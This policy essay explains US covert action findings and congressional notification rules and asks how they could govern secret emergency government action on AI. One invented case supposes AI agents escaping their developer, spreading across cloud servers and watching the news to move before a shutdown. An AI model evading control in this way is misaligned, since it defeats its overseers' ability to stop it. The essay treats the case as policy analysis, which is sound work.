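# Covert action findings and notice to the intelligence committees as a model for secret emergency action on AI

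## How the United States authorises secret action and tells Congress

United States law defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden (50 U.S.C. 3093, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has historically carried out most of it. Its officers have placed articles in foreign newspapers, passed money to political parties, organised the overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953 and armed the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army in the 1980s. L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general, recounts these operations in *The Agency and Hill*, a CIA history of the agency's dealings with Congress. He distinguishes such actions inside a country from spying, which gathers information about it.

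"Covert" also differs from "clandestine". *Covert Action* (Cumming, 2006) cites the Pentagon's dictionary, which says that a clandestine operation conceals the operation itself, while a covert one conceals who is behind it. For example, an explosion at a port that nobody can trace to the United States is covert, while planting a microphone that nobody finds is clandestine. Secretly shutting down a data centre will usually be covert, because its customers will notice within minutes and only the identity of the culprit will be in doubt.

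### The finding, and who hears of it

A president who wants a covert action must first make a "finding", a signed determination that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. No agency may spend money on the operation until the finding exists. In an emergency the president may decide first, provided that someone makes a written record at the time and the finding follows within 48 hours. If the operation later changes significantly, the president must report the change to Congress in the same way as the original, usually in a "memorandum of notification".

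Few people in Congress learn of covert action findings. Findings normally go to the two "intelligence committees", the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. A smaller group, the "Gang of Eight", consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee. The president may add other congressional leaders to the eight.

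Subsection (c) of the statute sets out three ways to report a finding to Congress. By default, the president reports it in writing to both full intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts.

The president may share a finding with only the eight leaders if he or she determines that limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". The leaders must still receive the finding before the action begins, along with a written statement of the reasons for limiting access. The other committee members must be told that the finding exists and given a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give the full committees access to the finding or send the eight leaders a new statement of reasons for continuing to restrict it.

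If the president has told nobody in advance, the statute requires him to "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. Presidents and Congress have disputed the meaning of "in a timely fashion" for decades. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* notes that a president who does not tell the eight beforehand appears to lose the option of telling only them afterwards, and must report to both full committees instead. However the president gives notice, the chair of each committee receives a copy of the signed finding.

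None of this gives Congress a veto. *Public Law 102-88* (1991), which set the present rules, provides that they do not make the committees' approval a condition for starting an operation. Senator Howard Baker had got a similar clause into the 1980 law. Legislators can object in private and later have some say over funding. The Congressional Research Service cites observers who think an administration would hesitate to go ahead over such objections. This is plausible, but it depends a good deal on the administration.

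### Four laws, from 1974 to 2010

Congress built this system in four steps, each after an operation or a briefing went wrong. Before 1974, only a few subcommittees oversaw the CIA, and they did so nominally. Several of their leaders knew in advance about the agency's effort to influence the Italian election of 1948, but for the period from then until the spring of 1961, Snider found no document proving beyond doubt that the agency had formally briefed them on a specific operation.

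The CIA's operations in Chile changed that. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the agency to keep Salvador Allende out of the Chilean presidency through propaganda and political money and, on a separate and more secret track, by arranging a military coup. According to the CIA history, there is no sign in agency records that anyone told the subcommittees about either effort. In April 1974 the agency's director, William Colby, described the propaganda campaign to a House subcommittee in closed session. Congressman Michael Harrington read the transcript and told the press about it. The Watergate scandal was in its final stage, and some members of Congress wanted to abolish covert action.

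The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, the mild alternative, became law that December. It barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action until the president had found the operation important to national security, and it required the president to describe each one to the "appropriate committees" in a timely fashion. Cumming also cites revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia as a cause of the amendment.

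A year later, the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, made the value of attaching the president's name clearer. It investigated CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders and found no documents showing that President Eisenhower or President Kennedy had authorised a killing, although the CIA had believed it was carrying out wishes from the highest levels of government. The committee also counted more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975, and reported that nobody outside the agency had ever reviewed three-quarters of them. That inquiry and a parallel one in the House led Congress to create the two permanent intelligence committees.

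By then eight committees were entitled to hear about every covert action, which the CIA considered unworkable. Many of the briefings had little value. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that they were oral and often cursory, and that the chairman, the senior minority member and the one or two aides who heard them could not tell their colleagues anything.

The Iranian hostage crisis then exposed the opposite problem, because President Carter's administration told no committee about two operations in Iran until they were over. In January 1980 CIA officers posing as a film crew smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran, and in April a military mission to free the hostages failed in the desert. Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood the decision not to tell them. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took it as a sign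 of distrust and suggested that in future the administration could tell a smaller group, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number of committees to be told of covert action from eight to two and allowed the president to tell only the Gang of Eight. Its sponsors could not cite the Iranian operations in public because the CIA's part in them was still secret, but according to the CIA history, those operations were undoubtedly the background to the Act.

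The next failure was the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan used neither channel. His administration secretly sold arms to Iran and spent the proceeds on the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Congress passed a tighter law in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, partly because of its language on how soon he would have to report an operation he had at first withheld.

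The version he accepted in 1991, with later additions, is still the law. It repealed Hughes-Ryan and defined covert action in statute for the first time. It also required findings to be in writing, to name the agencies taking part and to comply with the Constitution and statutes, and it barred presidents from approving operations after the fact. It kept the phrase "timely fashion" but set no specific time limit.

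The 2010 amendments came out of a dispute over the Gang of Eight. The Washington Times (2010) reported House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's claim that CIA officials had misled her in a briefing to the eight about secret interrogation procedures. The House intelligence committee proposed to take the decision about limited briefings away from the president and let the committees write the rules. After the White House threatened a veto, the two sides compromised on written reasons, the review every 180 days, the general description for members outside the eight, and an explicit right for the committees to request the legal basis of an operation. In the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010), Senator Bond, who supported the compromise, conceded that the clause on the general description was "somewhat weaker than our original language".

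In three of the four rounds, the White House got something in return for accepting more oversight. In 1980 it got a smaller audience, in 1991 an open-ended deadline, and in 2010 continued control over who was told. Anyone who wants to copy the law for another purpose would probably have to bargain over the same points.

### Why anyone proposes it for AI

The proposal to borrow from this law for AI comes mainly from Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) starts with AI tools that the military and intelligence agencies might use: systems that could start a conflict or use force on their own, systems whose output leads directly to someone's detention, and tools whose discovery by an adversary could cause a dangerous diplomatic crisis.

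She suggests that the president should have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses such a tool. The determination would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use is necessary and lawful and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Certain congressional committees would be notified within a short period. If presidential sign-off proved too slow or burdensome, cabinet members could sign for their own departments.

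Deeks bases her case on how the covert action law shapes a decision before anyone acts on it. The president cannot later claim ignorance. He has to state that the operation is necessary, which makes it more likely that someone has looked at the alternatives. Several administrations have had lawyers from across the government review draft findings. A few people outside the executive branch can offer a "reality check" on the need for secrecy and on the consequences if the secret came out. Speaking at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026, Deeks added the political reason that people who disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable can often still agree on a procedure.

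Deeks writes about the government's own AI, but the covert action law is, if anything, more attractive as a model for secret emergency action against someone else's AI, such as an order to seize, disable, copy or restrict a company's data centres, cloud accounts or models. A court case or a public rule-making would take weeks and warn the target. A finding can start as a spoken decision, and the president can at first limit notice to eight members of Congress. Even so, the president has to take responsibility for the order, and some people who do not work for the president learn of it. The procedure demands little of the president, so officials could still follow it in an emergency, but that also raises doubt about how much it would prevent.

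### Three cases

Three invented cases make the question concrete.

In the data-centre case, a foreign company is running an AI model with weights stolen from an American developer. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. The president orders the CIA to disable the data centre through its cooling system and leave no trace of American involvement.

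The existing statute fits this case closely because the target is abroad and the American role stays hidden. Using a cyberattack does not exempt the operation, since the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) confirms that the notice rules cover cyber capabilities when the government uses them in a covert action. The president signs a finding and chooses a route for notifying Congress. Legislators would ask much the same questions as they would about any sabotage, such as how good the evidence of theft is and what the foreign government will do if it finds out. They might also ask a question particular to AI, which is whether other copies of the weights exist, because wrecking one building would then achieve little.

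The cut-off case takes place in the United States. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have escaped the control of the company that ran them and spread to rented servers in several American clouds. The president wants the cloud companies to cut them off tonight. He wants no announcement, because the agents can read the news and might move before the order takes effect.

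The covert action statute very likely does not apply, because it concerns conditions abroad. If Congress had passed a similar law for emergencies like this one, the president could decide at nine in the evening, an aide would write the decision down, and by ten the eight leaders would have heard how many servers were involved, which company had lost control and what officials feared would happen by morning.

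The pretext case begins with the same order, given on the same evening for the same stated reason, but the danger is invented or officials have exaggerated a minor fault. The servers hold the work of an AI company that competes with one the president favours. The real aim is to cripple that competitor, or to give the president's circle sole control of its model.

The leader being briefed cannot tell the cut-off case from the pretext case, because both come with the same signed page and the same urgency, quite possibly from officials who believe what they are saying. The cases differ in the president's motive and the facts on the servers, and that night the government controls what the leader is told about both. The existing statute lets the intelligence committees request documents about a covert action, and an AI statute modelled on it could do the same, but the documents would come from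 the agencies that carried out the order.

A real emergency should become easier to tell from a pretext over time. If the emergency was real, the cloud companies have logs of the agents' activity, and the developer gets its servers and model back once the danger has passed. If it was a pretext, the logs are missing or thin, and a month later the developer is still shut out or someone else is running its model. Members of Congress who learned of the order on the first night could check later which of these had happened. If nobody outside the executive branch knew of the order, the developer might be the only one asking, and it may not know who cut it off.

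## What a finding must say, and how broad it can be

The signed finding that a congressional leader sees in an emergency can be very short. The 1991 law sets five conditions for a finding. They control how the president approves an operation and who takes part in it, but they do very little to limit how large it can become.

### The five conditions

A finding must be in writing, though in an emergency the text may follow within 48 hours. Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, writes in *An Overt Turn on Covert Action* (2009) that presidents once approved some operations by "winks and nods". The Church Committee found no presidential order behind the assassination plots. A written finding makes it much harder to dispute later what the president approved and when.

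Apart from the 48-hour allowance for paperwork, the president also cannot approve an operation after it has happened, as Reagan did with an arms shipment to Iran. Officials who act on their own therefore cannot count on a later signature to protect them.

The finding must name every government agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. For example, if the National Security Agency wrote the code that disabled the foreign data centre, the finding would have to name it. Without this requirement, a president could give the work to an office that the intelligence committees would not think to ask about. Staff from outside the CIA must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules.

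The rules also cover outsiders, but more loosely. Iran-Contra depended on them. Israel helped sell the missiles to Iran, and a nominally private American crew was flying rifles and ammunition to the Contras when Nicaraguan forces shot down their plane. A finding must now disclose whether the president expects any third party to fund the operation or take a significant part in it. The U.S. Code only requires the finding to specify "whether" a third party will be involved, so a finding could apparently state that a foreign government will help without identifying it.

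Finally, a finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute, so a president cannot use a secret finding to set aside, say, a law that forbids funding a particular rebel group. The Harvard Law Review note *Requiem for a Heavyweight* (2024) quotes two nominees for CIA general counsel, one chosen by President Trump and one by President Biden. Both took the view that this condition does not cover customary international law or "non-self-executing" treaties, which courts will not enforce until Congress passes a statute. On this reading, a finding could authorise sabotaging a data centre in another country, even though doing so would probably breach that country's sovereignty.

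### What the conditions leave out

None of the five conditions limits how long a finding lasts, whom it can target or how many operations it can cover. A separate subsection sets the main limit on aims by forbidding covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. Trump's nominee told senators that it is "up to the President" to define the scope of a covert action.

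*Requiem for a Heavyweight* compares this with nineteenth-century trade laws that the Supreme Court upheld. Those laws let the president judge whether a vague condition held, such as whether a trade measure served the public interest, but Congress had already fixed what would follow if it did. The covert action statute leaves both the judgement and the response to the president. The note still predicts that the statute would survive a court challenge, because presidents have directed secret intelligence work since George Washington.

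Radsan thinks the law requires more detail than its text states, which he infers from what Congress was trying to achieve. He thinks a single sentence saying that national security requires comprehensive covert action against al-Qaeda would not be enough. A finding should explain why the foreign country matters, what types of action the president is approving and how they fit with the rest of American policy towards that country. This explanation "could fit on a page, but not in a line". In practice, the amount of detail has depended on political pressure. President Carter's early findings were short and broad, and he added detail after members of Congress complained. By the end of his term he was using two types, one for a single country or issue and a generic one for "transnational issues".

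A finding broad enough to cover many later operations without a new one is a "standing finding".

### When an old finding needs fresh notice

The president must notify Congress of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding, in the same way as he would report a new one. In 2010 Congress added six factors for him to consider when deciding what counts. Suppose that the CIA already has a finding that lets it sabotage foreign data centres running stolen weights, and a year later it wants to disable another one. Officials would have to consider whether the attack:

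- Involves a significant risk of loss of life. Shutting off the cooling mostly endangers machines, so they could answer no, unless the servers also run something like a hospital's systems.
- Requires an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations. It doesn't if the old finding already covers data centres in general. The broader the original finding, the less often this factor will apply.
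- Costs significant money or other resources. A repeat attack with code that the agency has already written might be cheap.
- Requires notice under the separate law on intelligence funding. This could happen if the CIA drew on its contingency reserve or used money that Congress had authorised for a different activity.
- Creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods. Reusing the same code gives defenders another chance to study it, so this factor would probably count in favour of notice.
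- Carries a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if it became public. This depends on the country, and the risk would be high if the building stood in an allied one.

The law does not specify how many factors must be present or how much weight each gets. The executive branch makes the assessment, and the committees may not know there was anything to assess. The factors also fit cyber operations poorly, because such operations can do a lot of economic damage while costing little and killing nobody. None of them covers the number of bystanders who would lose service.

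Another part of the statute partly fills the gap by requiring agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of all covert actions, including significant failures. Members may therefore hear about a smaller operation even if nobody classed it as significant, though possibly only afterwards. The Congressional Research Service describes the law as emphasising prior notice for "each separate activity", but under a standing finding the executive can largely decide where one activity ends and another begins.

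### The memorandum of 17 September 2001

The best-documented standing authority is a memorandum of notification that President George W. Bush signed six days after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The full text is not public, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) quotes the part on detention in its chapter *Overall History and Operation*. The memorandum authorised the CIA's director to capture and detain people who posed a "continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans and American interests, or who were planning terrorist activities.

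Before then, the CIA had limited authority to detain named individuals until prosecutors charged them. The memorandum described who could be detained instead of naming them. According to the committee, it gave the agency significant discretion over whom to detain, on what factual basis and for how long. It did not mention interrogation, but the CIA's secret prisons and interrogation programme both developed from this authority. Within about a month, CIA officers had considered at least four countries as hosts for detention sites.

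Radsan cites a Washington Post report that the memorandum was ten pages long, with two appendices, and that it amended a counterterrorism finding President Reagan had signed on 12 May 1986. If so, a Cold War finding was the starting point for a worldwide campaign against al-Qaeda fifteen years later.

The evidence on killing is also less direct than that on detention. Radsan describes a post-9/11 plan to capture or kill al-Qaeda members, and treats the drone strike that killed six people in Yemen in November 2002 as a covert action. He infers that the authority probably relied on a list of targets, and that the CIA revised the list more than the White House did. The CIA director may therefore have decided when to strike some of the people on it. Radsan, who worked at the agency at the time, presents this as informed speculation.

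The detention programme lasted until January 2009, when President Obama ordered the CIA to close its remaining sites. The covert action statute had no provision that would have made Bush's wider plan expire, and Radsan, writing that year, thought the plan probably continued in some classified form.

### Two later authorities known from the press

In 2018, President Trump reportedly signed a finding that let the CIA carry out disruptive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, often without approval from the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that normally screens such proposals. The finding also reportedly loosened restrictions on attacking banks and lowered the standard of proof for attacking charities, media organisations and other bodies suspected of working for hostile intelligence services. The evidence comes from a Yahoo News investigation based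 on unnamed former officials, which its lead reporter summarised in Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020).

Chesney (2020), in *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace*, notes that approval times reportedly fell from as much as a year or more to a matter of weeks, and that the CIA had carried out more than a dozen operations. He was fairly relaxed about this, since the news story he was discussing identified no notable failures and did not claim that anyone had broken American law. He also doubted that a reported change to the rules on critical infrastructure, such as petrochemical plants, let the agency act without limits.

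The data-centre case might not need a new finding if the reports are accurate and the authority still stands. If the foreign company is in one of the four named countries, the CIA could conclude that it already has permission. The remaining question would then be whether the sabotage is a significant undertaking.

The 2025 authority for Venezuela also became public through the press. The New York Times reported in October that Trump had signed a finding for CIA action there. The finding allowed lethal and other covert operations in Venezuela and across the Caribbean, according to Delgado's *Trump secretly authorizes CIA covert operations in Venezuela, New York Times reports*. Trump acknowledged the same day that he had authorised the CIA to act. Castanet's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela* reports that he gave two reasons, drugs and the claim that Venezuela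 had emptied its prisons into the United States, and declined to say whether the authority covered President Nicolás Maduro. American officials said privately that the goal was to drive Maduro from power, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration authorizes covert CIA action in Venezuela* (2025).

By the end of December the CIA had carried out what appeared to be the campaign's first strike on land. Michigan Public (2025) suggested that Trump might have expected Congress to scrutinize a CIA strike less than a military one. In January American forces seized Maduro in Caracas. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA advised Trump against supporting Venezuela's democratic opposition* (2026) reported that CIA operatives were deployed before and throughout that mission.

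The October finding did not necessarily authorise the seizure. The government openly acknowledged the seizure as its own operation, and gathering intelligence for a military raid is not covert action under the statute. But without the finding's text, the public cannot tell whether it also covered removing a head of state, since Trump justified it by drugs and migration.

### The arguments for and against breadth

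The main arguments for broad findings are that they save time and can cover targets that nobody can name in advance. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, observed that under a narrow finding, the agency must return to the president whenever the scope of an operation changes. Radsan adds that presidents lack the time and expertise to settle every detail. For example, a company holding stolen model weights can copy them to another building overnight, which would make a finding that names only the first building useless.

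I find the argument from speed weaker than the argument from unforeseeable targets.

The law already lets a president approve a covert action before signing the finding. The long waits reported before 2018 came from National Security Council review, which a president can shorten without signing a broader finding.

Congress wanted the president to think about each significant operation. The argument against a standing finding is that he may think about the matter only once, when he signs it, and leave later decisions to the CIA. Radsan warns that the agency could end up carrying out its own wishes instead of the president's. Legislators, too, can question the general plan at the start but may never get a chance to question a particular target.

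Turner thought Congress would push for narrow findings and the CIA for broad ones. Radsan suspects the incentives may have changed. CIA officers who fear prosecution may want detailed instructions, while cautious committee members may prefer a vague finding because they can then blame whoever supplied the missing details. If he is right, the committees may not demand detail even when a law relies on them to do so.

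### Two findings for the data-centre case

A narrow finding for the foreign data centre could read:

> I find that a single CIA operation, without third parties, to disable the cooling system of Company X's data centre at Site Y within 60 days is necessary to support the foreign policy objective of denying Company X the use of stolen American model weights, and is important to the national security of the United States.

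A broad one could read:

> I find that operations by the CIA and the National Security Agency, with third parties where useful, to disrupt foreign AI infrastructure that threatens the United States are necessary to support the foreign policy objective of preserving American leadership in AI, and are important to the national security of the United States.

Both sentences appear to meet the five conditions, although Radsan would probably reject the broad one because it names no country and explains so little. A year later, the narrow finding permits nothing, so if Company X had reopened next door, the president would have to sign a new finding or a memorandum of notification and report it to Congress.

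Under the broad finding, the two agencies could do all of the following without another signature:

- Attack the same building again each time the company repairs it.
- Disable a different company's data centre in a friendly country, even if that company trained its own model and stole nothing.
- Corrupt the stored weights of a foreign model, or cut the power and network links of the building that holds them.
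- Pay an employee of a foreign cloud provider to do the work, or ask an allied intelligence service to do it.
- Sabotage a foreign competitor of an American developer that the president favours, if officials are willing to call the competitor a threat.

The president would still have to notify Congress of any of these that he judged significant. The attack in a friendly country should count as significant because of the diplomatic risk, but he could plausibly decide that another attack on the original building did not.

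A president who mainly worried that the stolen weights would be moved could authorise the CIA, for six months, to disable any foreign data centre where it had confirmed that a copy of them was running. The agency could then follow the copies from one building to the next without the president signing a new finding, but it could not use the finding against a company that had stolen nothing.

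## What the eight notified leaders can and cannot do

A congressional leader who reads a finding and thinks it is too broad or wrong has no power to stop the operation. The president only has to tell the leader about it. People often confuse this notice requirement with three stronger arrangements.

### Notice, consultation, consent and veto

In the cut-off case, notice means the president tells the eight leaders at ten in the evening that the cloud companies will disconnect the servers that night. If he consulted them, he would ask for their views while he could still change his mind. If he needed their consent, he could not order the companies to act until the leaders agreed, much as he cannot ratify a treaty until the Senate approves it. If the leaders had a veto, the order would go ahead unless they rejected it.

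In 1980 Congress hoped the President would consult it in advance. According to the Senate report on the bill, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, these talks would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". But the law requires only notice, and Senator Baker's clause rules out any requirement for consent.

Three years later, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court made a veto much harder to create. It held that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote, because Congress must pass a bill to do so and send it to the president. A new law that let eight legislators block an AI emergency order would very probably be unconstitutional for the same reason.

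Even people who receive these briefings can overestimate their rights under the law. In December 2005, Senator Jay Rockefeller complained that officials had never given briefed members a chance to approve or disapprove of President Bush's secret surveillance programme. He may have been right, but the notice law did not entitle him to that choice.

### Five ways to push back

| Lever | Time before it could take effect | Can a member bound to secrecy use it? |
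|---|---|---|
| Objecting privately to the president | Minutes | Yes |
| Telling the full intelligence committees | A day or more | Unclear, because no rule settles it |
| Refusing to refill the CIA's reserve fund | Up to a year | Only with colleagues who also know |
| Passing a law | Months | Only with colleagues who know at least the outline |
| Speaking in Congress | Minutes, once the chamber or a committee is sitting | Only by ending the secrecy |

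A private objection works if the president cares what the leader thinks or fears what the leader might do later. Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee in 2009, called it "nuts" for members to claim they could do nothing, and said he had once gotten President Bush to change a policy by complaining.

The 1980 law's sponsors expected the eight leaders to inform the full committees. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said they would do so "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate", under procedures that the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules in 2013, and members who had taken part in these notifications said the executive branch had insisted on the practices that did exist. A leader who wants to tell colleagues can therefore cite the sponsors'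 expectation, but no committee rule. Huddleston also seems to have had a joint decision in mind, which would involve the four leaders who always come from the president's party.

Cutting off funding is a slow way for the eight leaders to stop a covert action, because the CIA usually has the money already. Congress puts money into the agency's Reserve for Contingencies every year, and the agency can use it to start a covert action without asking anyone. The eight can try to stop Congress from refilling the reserve, but to do so they would have to persuade the two committees, which would mean telling them something about the operation.

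Congress can also forbid a type of operation by law, possibly in the classified part of the annual intelligence bill. The president can veto the bill, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution protects members from being "questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress, so prosecutors could not charge a senator for revealing a covert action on the Senate floor. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Senator Mike Gravel when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The clause did not protect his arrangement to publish them as a book, so a leader who told a newspaper about an operation would probably be taking a legal risk. The leader's own chamber can also punish a disclosure, up to expulsion. Under a 1976 Senate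 resolution, the intelligence committee can vote to release a secret, though this is slower. If the president objects within five days, the matter can go to the full Senate.

### The case against briefing only eight, and the replies

Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, set out the main criticism in a letter to President Bush in January 2006. Members at these briefings could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss what they heard with other committee members. The Congressional Research Service also records other critics' complaints that presidents overused the procedure and gave members too little information for real oversight.

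The complaint about overuse rests on a standard from 1991, when the legislators who negotiated the final bill wrote that presidents should brief only the eight when an operation was so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know. They expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own staff in the same way. The cut-off case would be hard to justify under this standard, because engineers at several cloud companies would have to carry out the order, and dozens of private employees could know about it before most members of the intelligence committees did.

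For sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, officials sometimes brief only the "Gang of Four", the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. No statute mentions this smaller group, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the committees have reportedly accepted the practice. Without a new law for domestic AI emergencies, a president who wanted to tell someone in Congress might choose these four.

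Defenders reply that limited briefings keep dangerous operations secret while still involving Congress. They point out that the eight can raise concerns with the president and one another, and can withhold money through the budget until the executive branch changes course.

The eight leaders do have some influence, as the defenders say. They can object privately, but anything more depends on persuading other legislators, and Harman's criticism was that the briefed members could not talk to those legislators. An AI law could easily answer part of her criticism by letting each leader bring one cleared lawyer and keep notes in a government safe.

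### The fight over access in 2009 and 2010

The House intelligence committee's 2009 bill, which the White House threatened to veto, would have removed the Gang of Eight provision. The Senate committee's version kept the president's power to brief only the eight but added conditions, and the House eventually accepted the Senate's approach.

The requirement to put reasons in writing changed little, because the old law already required a statement of reasons without specifying its form. In the cut-off case, the general description given to other committee members might be only "an urgent action concerning computer networks", but it would at least let a member ask the chair about it.

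Under 50 U.S.C. 3093(c)(5), a president who wants to keep limiting access to a finding must send his reasons every 180 days, but only to the leaders who received the original notice. A common summary, by the Congressional Research Service, makes this review sound stronger by saying that the reasons must go to all members of the committees. The president can renew the restriction any number of times. A committee member outside the eight could therefore know for years that a restricted finding exists without learning why it is still restricted.

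### The levers on the night of an emergency

If Congress extended the same rules to domestic AI emergencies, the leaders in the cut-off case would hear about the order at ten at night, and the companies would have disconnected the servers by morning. The leaders could change what happens that night without warning the AI agents only by objecting privately.

The leader could ask that the cloud companies copy the servers' contents and logs before disconnecting them, or that the order expire after three days unless the president renews it. Either request would be more useful than asking the president to cancel the order. A president facing a real emergency could agree to either with little downside, provided that copying did not delay the cut-off. A president using the emergency as a pretext would have to either refuse, which might make the leader suspicious, or agree and leave behind evidence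 that could expose him.

Speaking out that night would be reckless if the emergency were real, because it could alert the agents. If the emergency were a pretext, speaking out could save the developer, which would learn who had given the order while a court could still act. A responsible leader who cannot tell which is true will probably stay silent, and a president who invents an emergency can count on that.

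Control over funding would do little in either case. Ordering a company to disconnect servers costs the government almost nothing, and the Reserve for Contingencies pays for the CIA's work, not for orders from other agencies to American companies.

A month later the leaders have more options. In the cut-off case there may be nothing left to stop, although Congress could still investigate how the agents escaped. In the pretext case, the committees could demand the logs, and Congress could refuse to pay for the computing power if the government itself was running the developer's model. A public speech would also be much less likely to help any escaped agents.

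### Who holds the eight seats in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). The new House convenes on 3 January. Jim Jordan will lead the House Republicans after beating Steve Scalise by 106 votes to 73, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rep. Jim Jordan of Ohio elected to lead House Republicans* (2026).

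Chuck Schumer will be Senate majority leader after defeating Chris Van Hollen in a secret ballot (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*). John Thune remains the Republican leader, according to KSCJ's *Thune Reelected as Republican Party Leader in U.S. Senate* (2026).

The committee seats are less settled, because the parties do not formally assign committee posts until January. Jim Himes will chair the House intelligence committee, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), and Mark Warner is in line to chair the Senate one, according to WVTF's *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* (2026). The current Republican chairs, Rick Crawford in the House and Tom Cotton in the Senate, would normally become the senior minority members.

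If Crawford and Cotton stay on, Jordan will be the only newcomer, replacing Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker. The group will still have four members from each party, as it does whoever wins an election.

The power that some of the eight hold outside the briefing will change in January, when Democrats replace members of President Trump's party as committee chairs and begin receiving the chairs' signed copies of each finding. WSHU's *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026) notes that Himes, as chair, would decide which agencies to examine and call to hearings. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a statement in which he objected that Crawford had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about how advanced chips reached China, and said the committee would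 pursue the matter the next year.

Control of Congress also strengthens Democrats' power to withhold funding. They will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But they don't need two-thirds to leave money out of a spending bill, and the president can veto the whole bill but cannot add the money. Withholding funds works only if he respects the limits Congress sets, and Rosa DeLauro, who expects to chair the House Appropriations Committee, told WSHU that the administration had already diverted funds to other uses.

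The new majorities could also write the procedures that Huddleston expected in 1980. Each intelligence committee could adopt a rule on when its leaders may share a restricted finding with the other members, and whether one leader can decide alone. Trump could not veto the rule, but he could still brief only the eight, and he might respond by telling them less.

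## What "in a timely fashion" means when notice is delayed

From 1986 to 1991, Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush fought Congress over how long a president who had given no prior notice of a covert action could wait and still report it "in a timely fashion". After the dispute, the law kept the phrase but still did not define it.

The 48-hour limit applies only to putting an oral decision in writing, so a president can meet it without telling anyone in Congress.

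### A small allowance for emergencies

The 1974 law applied the phrase "in a timely fashion" to every report of a covert action. In 1980 Congress asked for prior notice instead, and kept the phrase only for the rare operation that a president had not reported beforehand.

When the 1980 law was passed, the recent example of delayed notice was President Carter's failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. Lloyd Cutler, Carter's White House counsel, helped negotiate the law. He told Kurtz (1986), in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*, that Carter had not planned to brief key legislators until the rescue was under way. Cutler said "in a timely fashion" gave a president "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months". He seems to have had in mind a short delay during a dangerous mission.

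Senator Huddleston made a similar distinction on the Senate floor. He said a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but could not claim it to withhold timely notice. William Proxmire, the only senator to vote against the bill, called the reporting requirement its "largest loophole".

### The Iran arms sales

Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, testified that the president orally approved the first arms shipments on 18 July 1985, while recovering from surgery. Israel sent American missiles to Iran in August, September and November, and Reagan had signed no finding for any of these shipments. According to *Intelligence Oversight* (Conner 1993), John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, demanded a finding after learning on 25 November that an airline secretly owned by the agency had carried some of the cargo. The CIA's general counsel had a draft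 ready the next day, and Reagan signed it on 5 December. The finding approved shipments that had already taken place and directed the agency not to tell Congress.

On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, which authorised direct sales to Iran. His administration kept that one from Congress too. Officials later testified that they had intended to say nothing until every American hostage in Lebanon was free, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Tight Curbs on Covert Actions*. The date of notice therefore depended on when the kidnappers released the hostages.

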